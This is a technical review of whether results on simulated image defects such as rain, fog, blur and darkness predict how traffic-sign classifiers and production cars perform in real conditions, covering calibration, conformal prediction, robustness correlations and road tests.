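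On 625 sequences of signs with few training examples, averaging raised accuracy only from 87.42 to 87.70 percent, which is within the variation between training runs. A network that has never properly learned what a sign looks like will presumably misread it in every frame. This effect is hard to see in GTSRB because its makers left out the rarest classes.

The uncertainty estimates did worse than the answers when images were combined. Meding and colleagues had calibrated their networks on single natural images, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.21 percentage points on those images to 2.88 on whole sequences. They suggest that averaging lowers confidence while accuracy rises, which would make the estimates too cautious. Groß and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they kept the original wrapper for the voted answers, with unreliability rising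 from 0.00094 to 0.00112. In both studies, the estimates needed recalibration once images were combined.

The 0.72 percent is an absolute figure, so a similar reduction in errors doesn't validate it. The wrapper has some protection against wrong assumptions about how often each kind of weather occurs. If it rains twice as often as the developer assumed, more readings end up in the rainy leaves, but the error rate within each leaf stays roughly the same. But if real rain is harder to see through than simulated rain, the bounds in all the rainy leaves are too low.

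Defects missing from the simulation are a particular problem for the best leaf. The tree does not check for stickers or branches, so it treats a partly covered sign on a clear day as a sign in good conditions. With the invented figures from the earlier snow and branches example, the error rate in that leaf would rise from 0.63 percent to about 1.2 percent, well above the guaranteed 0.72 percent.

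### Ensembles and conformal prediction

One alternative to a wrapper is a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. Strong disagreement between them indicates an uncertain answer. An ensemble needs no rain sensor, but it takes several times as much computing, and its estimates have no statistical guarantee. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* reports that Jöckel and Kläs compared the two methods in 2021 and concluded that estimates from outside the classifier are especially useful in unfavourable conditions, such as when training data are scarce.

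Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee, but of a different kind. It returns a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. *PUNCC*, a paper on a software library for the method, describes the steps. The developer chooses a measure of how badly a label fits an image, such as 1 minus the softmax score, and calculates it for the true label of every calibration image. With 999 images, the threshold for 95 percent is the 950th smallest value. The set for a new image contains every label whose value doesn't exceed the threshold.

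The rainy stop sign in the earlier example scored 0.41 for "stop" and 0.47 for "no entry", so the values are 0.59 and 0.53. With a threshold of 0.7, the set contains both labels. The car then has reason to slow down, even though the classifier's top answer was wrong.

The guarantee holds if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order (*Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings*, 2023). Altered images violate this assumption in two ways. First, calibration images of the same sign are more alike than images of different signs, so the order matters. A developer can fix this by using one random image per sign, but this makes the calibration set much smaller. Second, a photograph taken in real rain doesn't come from the same source as photographs with simulated rain, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the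 guarantee may fail after such a shift.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) argues that the standard guarantee has little practical meaning when the calibration set is small, and proposes one that is informative at any size. The standard guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With one image from each of 392 signs and a target of 95 percent, the prediction sets from one calibration could contain the right label anywhere from about 93 to 97 percent of the time.

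The 95 percent is also an average over conditions. If the set contains the right label for 97 percent of dry images and 77 percent of rainy ones, and one image in ten is rainy, the guarantee is met exactly, even though coverage in the rain is well below 95 percent. The wrapper gives separate bounds for dry and rainy conditions, but this requires the calibration images in every leaf to be an independent and representative sample of the images the car encounters in those conditions.

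*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods directly. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For sets of labels, combining the methods worked best, particularly at maintaining the stated probability under different conditions.

Terminology and requirements in this field are not yet settled. In August 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification on uncertainty quantification in AI systems, TS 25223. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a project in which researchers and companies contribute to the specification.

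### Noticing that conditions no longer match

All these guarantees depend on how closely the road resembles the calibration data, so a car could try to monitor that resemblance. Farhad and colleagues compare the statistical distribution of recent images with that of the training images and convert the distance between them into an expected error rate. They trained a network on original GTSRB images, then assembled batches with a growing share of images from outside the intended conditions. They measured the distance and error rate for each batch and fitted a curve to the results. They suggest using the output in an uncertainty wrapper to check whether the car is still within its intended conditions.

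Farhad and colleagues' method evaluates batches of images rather than single images. In a synthetic driving example, it needed about 140 samples for a reliable result, and a car that has just driven into fog doesn't have that many foggy images yet. Farhad and colleagues chose simulated corruptions to represent images from outside the intended conditions, whereas Groß and colleagues treated simulated haze and rain as part of normal driving. A carmaker that combines the two methods must first decide how severe rain has to be before it stops being a quality factor and becomes a reason to distrust the classifier altogether.

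## Do results on simulated defects predict results on natural ones?

Groß and colleagues assumed that their findings on simulated defects would hold for natural ones. Researchers test such an assumption on many models, because one model that does well on both kinds of image may simply be a good model. They check whether the models that do better on one kind also do better on the other, usually with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 if the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

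The largest comparisons used everyday objects and street scenes, not cropped traffic signs. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.92, and the researchers drew nearly opposite conclusions.

### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 that developers had tried to make more robust, and 30 trained on much more data. The conditions included 38 kinds of synthetic image corruption.

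There were seven natural shifts. One was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the procedure used to build ImageNet's test set. Another was ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Four used video frames, and the last consisted of photographs that a particular network had misclassified.

Comparing models on shifted images alone can mislead, because a generally better model tends to do better on everything. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80 percent on ordinary images to 75 percent on shifted ones, and another falls from 90 to 76. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images but has lost far more. To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness:

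ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary images, and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted ones. β(x) is the accuracy on shifted images expected of a model with ordinary training whose accuracy on ordinary images is x. To find β, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a straight line to the results of the models with ordinary training. On ImageNetV2, these models lay almost exactly on the line.

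Suppose the line puts the logit of a model's accuracy 0.55 lower on shifted images. An ordinary model with 80 percent accuracy on unshifted images would then get 70 percent on shifted ones, and one with 90 percent would get 84 percent. The first model in the example has an effective robustness of 75 − 70 = +5 points, and the second has 76 − 84 = −8 points.

A model with positive effective robustness can still be less accurate on shifted images than an ordinary model. Networks trained on images altered specifically to fool them averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore also look at the plain change in accuracy on shifted images, which they call relative robustness.

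They then asked whether models with high effective robustness to simulated corruptions also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so either measure explains only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Robustness to some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, better predicted robustness on the newly collected photographs, but none was a consistent predictor across all the natural shifts. Models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur were not noticeably more robust on the new photographs.

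Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but a network trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

These results count against the idea that robustness is a single property that any hard test can measure. They are weak evidence about rain or dirt, because none of the seven natural shifts consists of photographs taken in bad weather or darkness. Taori and colleagues leave open the possibility that results on a specific simulated defect predict results on a specific natural one.

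### Simulated blur against real blur

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested whether methods that help on simulated defects also help on real blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs in 100 classes. Every method that had reduced errors on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, including larger networks, pre-training on more data and varied augmentation. The best network on the real blur was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the combination that also did best on ImageNet-C.

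*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same experiment and finds that the models ranked similarly on real and simulated blur. One network, trained on speckle noise, misclassified an average of 62 percent of images across four simulated blurs and 56.9 percent of the real blurry photographs.

This is closer to what a tester of sign classifiers needs, because it compares a simulated defect with its natural counterpart. But it covers only one defect, and photographs that people label "blurry" on Flickr are probably not much like frames from a moving car.

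Models can rank differently even under two simulated blurs. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) compared how networks ranked under standard defocus blur and under blurs caused by lens errors. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.276, so two randomly chosen networks came out in the same order only about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. Defocus depends on aperture and distance, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by the camera's software depends on none of these. The blurred images look alike to a person but differ in their spatial structure, so a detector that works on one kind of blur may fail on another.

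Hendrycks and colleagues also found natural shifts on which augmentation hardly helped. They trained networks to recognise types of shop from Google Street View pictures taken in North America. The error rate rose from 27.2 to 28.6 percent on pictures from an older camera, but to 56.7 percent on French shops. With four kinds of augmentation, the error rate on French shops was still between 55.4 and 59.3 percent. French shopfronts look different even in a sharp picture, so training on simulated blur doesn't prepare a network for them. The same presumably applies to foreign traffic signs.

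### Which simulated defects to include

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for selections of simulated defects that better predict robustness to natural shifts. They started with 40 defects and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how far training a network on one protects it against the other.

Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50 percent of its accuracy in haze, one trained on haze keeps 90 percent, and one trained on steam keeps 80 percent. Steam training then provides 30 of the 40 points gained by training on haze itself, or 0.75. If haze training provides 0.65 of the gain that steam training provides on steam, the overlap score is the average of the two, 0.70. Negative scores count as zero.

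Laugros and colleagues used these scores to sort the 40 defects into six categories. Five roughly match blurs, fine-grained noise, lighting, colour changes and spatial changes such as rotation, and the sixth is mixed. They then drew 1,000 random selections of defects for each of several designs and tested 21 models. For each selection, they correlated the models' average loss of accuracy on the simulated defects with their loss on five natural test sets.

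| Categories included | Defects from each | Defects in total | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Spreading six defects over more categories raised the correlation from 0.668 to 0.716, and adding more defects per category raised it further. When Laugros and colleagues kept 12 defects from all six categories but let some categories dominate, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which consists of sequences of slightly changing images, had average correlations between 0.65 and 0.70.

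The improvements are modest and were measured on 21 models. A correlation of 0.7 from 21 independent models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.87. All the selections used the same models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than that interval implies, but another set of models could still give a different order. The improvements did not extend to ImageNetV2, which both existing benchmarks predicted better (correlations of 0.86 and 0.92) than the best new design did (0.79 on average).

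The advice still takes little work to follow for traffic signs. A tester could train one ordinary classifier and one for each of the nine defects that Groß and colleagues simulated, then use these ten classifiers to measure the overlap of all 36 pairs of defects. If haze and steam on the lens overlap heavily, an average that counts both equally gives poor visibility double weight.

### Real snow, fog and darkness

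Laugros and colleagues' natural test sets contain drawings, artistic renditions and objects from odd angles, but no set devoted to bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested real weather, but on a different task, semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or traffic sign. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes.

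Agnihotri and colleagues took models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 standard filters at severity 3, and on real photographs from ACDC taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. They list 26 combinations of network designs for Cityscapes. The table adds a 95 percent confidence interval for r and the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order in both tests, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π if the scores follow a normal distribution. Both calculations assume that the 26 combinations are independent models.

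| Simulated defect | Real condition | r | 95% interval | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

Because many of the models share components, the true intervals are probably wider.

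Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that "we do not need to go into the wild" to photograph such conditions. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats the claim and cites even the weak positive correlations for fog and brightness as further support.

The other rows don't support this. For fog and night, the simulated score is little better than chance at predicting which of two models will do better in the real condition, and the data are compatible with no relationship at all. Rain is missing from the table because the 15 standard filters don't include it. A carmaker that relied on the average of 0.759 would have no evidence on rain and almost none on fog and darkness, which are among the conditions it most needs to know about. Finding out that simulated snow was a good guide and simulated fog a poor one required ACDC's real photographs.

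The paper is more careful elsewhere. It limits the conclusion to comparisons between models, and says that simulated defects are not universally reliable.

The filters may explain the weak results. As Kar and colleagues pointed out, the standard fog filter doesn't make the fog thicker with distance. The standard brightness filter lightens pictures, so it resembles overexposure more than night. A filter that darkened pictures might have done better.

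It is harder to explain why simulated snow gave the highest correlation of all, since Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a human observer. Simulated frost predicted real fog better than simulated fog did, although with so few models that difference could be chance. Evidently, simulated defects don't have to look realistic to people for the results to rank models correctly. This weakens Groß and colleagues' argument that their results should transfer because the defects look realistic, but it doesn't show that the results don't transfer.

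### Why one study finds 0.24 and another 0.76

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they account for accuracy on ordinary images. With ImageNetV2 as the natural test, Laugros and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy and found average correlations of 0.69 to 0.79 for their own selections of defects and about 0.86 or more for ImageNet-C. Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted images beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, and found a correlation of only 0.24 for a similar set of corruptions.

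The loss of accuracy still depends on a model's general accuracy. On the invented line above, ordinary models with accuracies of 60, 80 and 90 percent lose about 14, 10 and 6 points on shifted images, though all three have zero effective robustness. If better models lose less on both simulated and natural shifts, the two losses will correlate even if the simulation resembles nothing natural. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that their models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a large network pre-trained on Instagram photographs.

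Agnihotri and colleagues used uncorrected scores as well. A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. Write r_sn for the correlation between simulated and natural scores, and r_sa and r_na for the correlation of each with ordinary accuracy. The correlation that remains among models of equal ordinary accuracy is

(r_sn − r_sa · r_na) / √((1 − r_sa²) · (1 − r_na²))

The paper doesn't report how strongly ordinary accuracy correlates with either score. If we assume a correlation of 0.85 with both, ordinary accuracy alone would produce a correlation of 0.85² = 0.72 between them. Controlling for ordinary accuracy would then reduce the observed 0.759 to a partial correlation of only 0.13, while the partial correlation for snow would be 0.52. Some correction is needed because *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* finds that segmentation models with better ordinary scores also tend to do better under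 simulated defects.

This may also be why averages predict so well. The average over 15 filters is a good measure of a model's general quality, less noisy than the fog filter alone, and general quality helps in real fog. Laugros and colleagues attribute the advantage of broad selections to the wider range of image features they cover, but a better measure of general quality would have the same effect. After removing general quality from the comparison, Taori and colleagues found that averaging many corruptions did not produce a useful predictor.

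The natural shifts differ as well. There is no reason to expect a network that copes with simulated noise to do especially well on new, clear photographs. ImageNetV2 may also be a less demanding test than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed most of the 11 to 14 percent loss of accuracy to biases in selecting the dataset's photographs, leaving 3.6 percent. If that is right, the dataset leaves little room for one model to show more robustness than another.

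Finally, the studies used different sets of models. Taori and colleagues excluded ordinary models when they calculated the 0.24, so it mainly describes networks that developers had tried to make robust, often by training on altered images. Agnihotri and colleagues' models differ mostly in design and size. A simulated test probably predicts less once developers train for it, because some will improve their scores in ways that don't carry over, as happened with Patch Gaussian in Mintun and colleagues' experiment.

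Whether to use the corrected or the uncorrected correlation depends on the decision a tester has to make. The uncorrected correlation suits a carmaker choosing between two finished classifiers, who wants the one that makes fewer mistakes in real fog, even if it does so only because it is better in general. A developer who wants to know whether training on simulated fog was worth the effort needs the corrected correlation. For traffic signs, the lower, corrected correlations are probably the better guide. Modern classifiers hardly differ in accuracy on GTSRB's unaltered images, so general quality does little to help a test with simulated defects predict how they differ in bad conditions.

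### Newer models, real cameras and medical images

All these comparisons used models from before 2025. Taori and colleagues tested models ranging from AlexNet to networks of about 2020, and the newest models that Agnihotri and colleagues list date from 2023.

Li and colleagues found that scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off for newer models trained on web images. Among nine such models, scores on common robustness tests had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 27 on Li and colleagues' own six distortions. When models score similarly on a simulated test, small chance differences decide their order, and their scores are less useful for predicting other results. Web-trained models may well cope better with natural defects too, since larger and more varied training data was what helped in Taori and colleagues' study. But Li and colleagues didn't pair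 their distortions with natural ones. A brief search found no classification study from 2025 or 2026 that tests many models on matching simulated and natural defects, though one may exist. It is therefore uncertain whether the older correlations hold for current models.

Some researchers photograph existing pictures again, a compromise between simulating defects in software and taking new photographs on the road. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 images displayed on a monitor, taken under different lighting and camera settings. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a 2025 successor that uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. In both, the camera photographs each picture with automatic settings and with 27 combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Shutter speeds range from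 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second.

The noise and overexposure in these images are real, yet the tester knows the correct label and every setting. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* reports that existing digital augmentations do not cover these shifts. Adding these images to training along with the usual augmentations made models more robust, even on conventional benchmarks. A carmaker could take similar images of real traffic signs with the camera it intends to install. These would provide natural counterparts to simulated darkness and exposure faults, but not to simulated rain or fog.

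Good laboratory results don't always carry over to medical practice. Taori et al. and Hendrycks et al. both mention neural networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks did well in the laboratory, but health workers in Thailand ran into problems using them in practice. Taori et al. add that classifiers for chest X-rays have also proved brittle. Neither example compares simulated defects with natural ones, so we can't tell from them whether a test with simulated blur or poor lighting would have predicted the problems.

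### A perfect ranking with the wrong error rate

Even if error rates on simulated and natural defects correlate perfectly, a carmaker can't tell from the simulated rate alone how often its classifier will fail. Suppose classifiers A, B and C misread 10, 15 and 20 percent of signs in simulated rain, but 2, 3 and 4 percent in real rain. The three pairs of error rates lie on a straight line, so r is exactly 1. The simulated test ranks the classifiers correctly but overstates each error rate fivefold.

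Pearson's correlation, r, does not measure how high the scores are overall, because multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves r unchanged. The table shows three sets of results in real rain that would each have a correlation of 1 with the same simulated test.

| | Classifier A | Classifier C | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in simulated rain | 10% | 15% | 20% |
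| Real rain is much easier | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Real rain is harder | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Real rain hardly separates them | 8% | 8.5% | 9% |

If the carmaker allows 5 percent errors in rain, all three classifiers fail the simulated test, and in the first case the carmaker would reject three acceptable classifiers. If it allows 25 percent, all three pass, and in the second case it would put dangerous ones on the road. In the third case, paying extra for A would hardly reduce errors. The correlations Agnihotri and colleagues report, including the 0.867 for snow, are compatible with any of these cases.

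There is little reason to expect error rates on simulated and natural defects to match, because the strength of a simulated defect is usually arbitrary. Becker and colleagues show that two programs offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 with visibly different results at the same level. Even within one program, level 3 of one defect can change an image far more than level 3 of another. The 62 percent error rate on simulated blur was fairly close to the 56.9 percent on real blur in the Flickr photographs, but it is an average over severities that the benchmark's designers chose. Leaving out the most severe levels would have lowered it without changing the error rate on the Flickr photographs.

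Becker and colleagues propose measuring the strength of each defect by comparing altered images with their originals. This makes different programs comparable but requires the original image. A photograph taken in real fog has no fog-free version that matches it pixel for pixel, so the same measurement can't establish which simulated level corresponds to the real fog. Becker and colleagues also say that their measurements describe the change in an image, not the difficulty of the task.

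A tester has to count errors on naturally degraded images to measure the error rate on them, but a few hundred images can be enough to reveal a large difference from the simulated rate. If the classifier misreads 8 of 400 independent signs in real rain, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate is about 0.9 to 3.9 percent, which excludes the 10 percent found in the simulation.

Such a result justifies dividing later simulated error rates by five only for classifiers that respond to the simulation in the same way. Suppose the developer now trains A on simulated rain, and its error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent in simulated rain but only from 2 to 1.5 percent in real rain. Dividing the new simulated rate by five would predict 0.4 percent, less than a third of the true rate. The tester therefore has to repeat the count on real images whenever the training changes, separately for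 each defect.

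## What happens with real traffic signs and on the road

Few public collections contain photographs of traffic signs in real rain, which testers need to count a classifier's errors in those conditions. Most of the evidence on traffic signs is therefore indirect. The most detailed comparison tests the same networks on GTSRB and on entirely computer-generated images of signs, and it includes no bad-weather photographs.

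### Rendered signs as training data and as test data

The rendered signs come from Synset Signset Germany, a dataset by Sielemann and colleagues with 105,500 images in 211 classes. The software starts with a clean drawing of a sign, fades its colours at random and marks some areas as dirty. A neural network trained on more than 200 worn signs turns the result into a realistic surface. A graphics program then places the sign in a scene and computes the lighting. Further steps add camera effects such as wrong exposure, lens flare, noise and up to 10 pixels of motion blur. Every image comes in two versions, one rendered with Cycles, which traces paths of light through the scene, and one with OGRE, which is faster but less exact.

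To measure how realistic these images are, Sielemann and colleagues trained the same type of network on different collections and tested each network on all of them. They used the 43 Signset classes that are also in GTSRB, and included CATERED, an older set of artificial signs made with the driving simulator CARLA. The table shows the share of signs that each network misclassified.

| Trained on | Errors on GTSRB | Errors on Signset (Cycles) | Errors on Signset (OGRE) | Errors on CATERED |
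|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 22.9% |
| Signset (Cycles) | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.6% |
| Signset (OGRE) | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 15.4% |
| CATERED | 23.6% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 13.9% |

The rendered signs work well as training data. A network trained on the Cycles images misclassified 1.7 percent of the GTSRB photographs, compared with 23.6 percent for one trained on CATERED. The Cycles-trained network still made about 17 times as many errors as the network trained on GTSRB itself.

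As test data, rendered signs give very different results from photographs. The GTSRB network misread 0.1 percent of photographs, but 10.6 percent of the Cycles images and 12.6 percent of the OGRE images. A tester using only rendered signs would overestimate its error rate on GTSRB more than a hundredfold. The tester would also pick the wrong network for GTSRB, because the Signset network is about 10 percentage points better on rendered signs but 1.6 points worse on photographs. On each of GTSRB, Signset and CATERED, a network trained on that collection performed best.

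Some of the extra errors on the rendered signs may have causes that also exist on the road. Signset includes night scenes, which GTSRB lacks, and its sign drawings follow the designs in use since 2017, whereas the GTSRB photographs date from 2010. Other errors may come from flaws in the rendering. Sielemann and colleagues take the gap as evidence that their images are a demanding test, but the table doesn't show how much of the difficulty would remain with real signs. Cycles and OGRE draw the same scenes, so the 2 extra points of error on the OGRE images are an artifact of the choice of graphics program.

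Unrealistic images do much less harm in training than in testing. For example, the software doesn't simulate the reflective coating on signs, so signs lit by headlights come out too dark. A network trained on these images learns to recognize signs darker than any on the road, which does little harm. In a test, however, every failure on such a sign counts as an error, even though a car might never make it. Sielemann and colleagues judge their images realistic enough for training, but say that test data must meet considerably higher requirements. Testers must be able to relate errors on artificial images to errors on real images that nobody has collected yet.

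Rendered signs are more useful for measuring the effect of a single change. The same team tested a GTSRB-trained network on three rendered sets that differed only in motion blur. Its robustness score, a measure of how reliably it gave the right answer, fell from 0.90 without blur to 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur. The score of 0.90 already reflects the network's general difficulty with rendered signs, but the further drop of 0.06 comes from the blur alone. The team also estimated which pixels had supported each answer. The sign's pixels provided 74 percent of the support without blur and 58 percent with strong blur, so the network relied more on the background as blur increased. A developer could look for the same tendency in photographs from a moving car.

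### Dark and bright photographs within GTSRB

Testers can avoid simulation by sorting the photographs they already have. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* calculated the brightness and contrast of each GTSRB image and used fixed thresholds to divide the images into low, medium and high groups. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* used such a division and reports that ordinary classifiers reached about 50 percent accuracy on the ten largest classes.

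That figure, unlike the usual 99 percent, comes from classifiers trained without images in the other kind of light. The official test set also contains dark photographs, and a network trained on the whole training set misreads almost none of them. Natural darkness of the kind found in GTSRB is therefore a serious problem only for a classifier that hasn't trained on it.

Splitting images by a brightness threshold gives the two halves different proportions of each class, because a sign with a large white area is brighter than a mostly blue one. The dark half may also contain few distinct signs, since a single sign under a tree can supply 30 dark images. If that sign comes out of the shade as the car approaches, its images fall on both sides of the threshold, and the classifier is then tested on a sign it was trained on.

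These problems are manageable, and GTSRB would support a small test of transfer. A researcher could assign each sign to training or testing, train a classifier on only the bright training images, and then test it on naturally dark photographs of test signs and on bright ones darkened by software to the same level. If both test sets had the same mix of classes, similar error rates would be evidence that software can imitate daytime underexposure. There seems to be no published result of this kind.

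Images can be selected in a similar way by size. TS-1M, the collection of 1.27 million sign images that Zhao and colleagues assembled from many countries, has a special test set of crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. Such crops typically show distant signs, so their coarseness doesn't have to be simulated. The set isn't entirely natural, however, because Zhao and colleagues enlarged the whole collection by about 30 percent with altered copies before taking the small crops from it. Based on their proportions, roughly one image in 20 in the full collection has artificial blur or noise.

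### Signs photographed at night and in bad weather

Most traffic sign collections were recorded in good conditions. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) used GTSRB, a Belgian and a Chinese collection, and two private Japanese ones, and describes all five as recorded in sunny weather. Some of GTSRB's spring and autumn recordings were probably not made in sunshine, but none of the five collections offers a proper test in rain or snow.

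Night-time performance is better documented. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) presents INTSD, a set of more than 11,000 night-time images from India with over 14,000 signs. Classifiers trained only on Indian daytime signs reached a macro-precision of 54 to 71 percent on it. The precision for a class is the share of images given that label that belong to it, and macro-precision averages this over all classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones. Finding the signs was even harder, and YOLO-TS, a detector trained on daytime images, scored 5.31 out of 100. Adding night images to the training data largely eliminated these losses.

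In CURE-TSR, by contrast, simulated darkening lowered accuracy by only a few percent. The two results come from different countries, networks and measures, so the difference between them doesn't measure transfer. But it is consistent with the INTSD images, which have glare, motion blur and sensor noise as well as low light. A filter that only lowers brightness doesn't produce glare, blur or noise. The INTSD researchers conclude that daytime images alone can't prepare a network for such conditions. They compared training with and without real night images, which doesn't show how much a good simulation of glare and noise would have helped.

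*YOLO-LLTS* (2025) tests a detector on real and artificial night scenes. The real scenes include CNTSSS, a new collection of 4,062 night images. To make the artificial ones, the researchers used the generative network CycleGAN to turn daytime street scenes from the German detection benchmark into night scenes. Comparing the detector's scores on CNTSSS and the artificial scenes would not show whether the latter are realistic, because the German benchmark has 43 sign categories and CNTSSS has only three broad ones. A valid comparison needs images of the same signs by day, at night and in simulated night.

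One of the four test videos that Mishra and colleagues recorded on Indian roads was filmed in real rain. Its 2,622 labelled frames contain 6,168 views of signs, but far fewer separate signs. The rain left drops on the lens, lowered the contrast and made the wet road reflect light into the camera. It also sometimes made the detector less confident. A test on ready-made crops can include the drops, low contrast and reflections, but not the detector's loss of confidence.

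The largest dataset on natural weather comes from the chipmaker Qualcomm and covers more than 60 countries. As mentioned earlier, *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* used this data and found lower miss rates in rain and snow than in clear weather. In fog, the system missed 0.72 percent of signs, compared with 0.52 percent in clear weather. These rates are weak evidence of how a camera alone would perform, because the system also uses a laser scanner, which detects the reflective coating on signs in any light. The rates also exclude signs that the system found but misread.

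Public data allow a fairly good test of sign reading at night, at least for Indian signs, but very little testing in real rain, fog or snow.

### Seventeen cars and seven signs

Testers can see on the dashboard how a production car has classified a real traffic sign. In a study published in 2021, researchers in Croatia put up newly made signs along a quiet campus road and drove 17 cars from 14 brands past them in dry daylight. They recorded the cars' readings of four speed limit signs and three signs banning overtaking. They then repeated the drive eight times with the signs altered in different ways, using black or white paper and graffiti.

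With unaltered signs, the cars displayed the right sign in 87 of 119 cases, nothing in 26 and the wrong sign in 6. In one of the six errors, a car displayed a 90 sign as a 30. Some brands don't display overtaking bans at all, which explains many of the 26 blanks. The six wrong readings are more surprising, since any good GTSRB classifier should read a new, clean sign correctly in daylight almost every time.

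Covering the red border with black paper reduced the share of correct displays from 73 to 59 percent. Small changes to the symbols had a much larger effect. One round of such changes, which included making a 60 resemble an 80, left 20 percent of the displays correct and 27 percent wrong. When paper covered half of each sign, or graffiti covered the symbols, the cars displayed nothing in at least 98 percent of cases.

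These alterations are simulated defects too, but the researchers applied them to the sign instead of the picture, so the light, lens and movement were real. The problem with labels remains, because a driver might also take a doctored 60 for an 80. The results also show that a car can display nothing, whereas a GTSRB classifier has to choose one of 43 answers for every image. Displaying nothing is usually less dangerous than displaying the wrong limit, but a benchmark that counts only right and wrong answers doesn't measure this difference.

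### One wrong limit in four

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, tested intelligent speed assistance in ordinary traffic in 2026. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, its staff drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for just over 4,500 miles in more than three weeks. They scored each car on the share of the distance for which it displayed the correct limit, and on the share of speed limit changes it displayed correctly. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* adds that the testers ignored delays of up to two seconds.

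| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The two scores differ because a wrong display often doesn't last long. Let A_D be the accuracy by distance and A_E the accuracy by changes. If every wrong stretch begins with a change that the car got wrong, then

1 − A_D = (1 − A_E) · w / L

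where w is the average length of a wrong stretch and L is the average distance between changes. For the MG, w/L is 8.7/25.7, or about a third. For the BMW it is about a sixth. The cars therefore either corrected themselves well before the next change or made most of their mistakes on short stretches.

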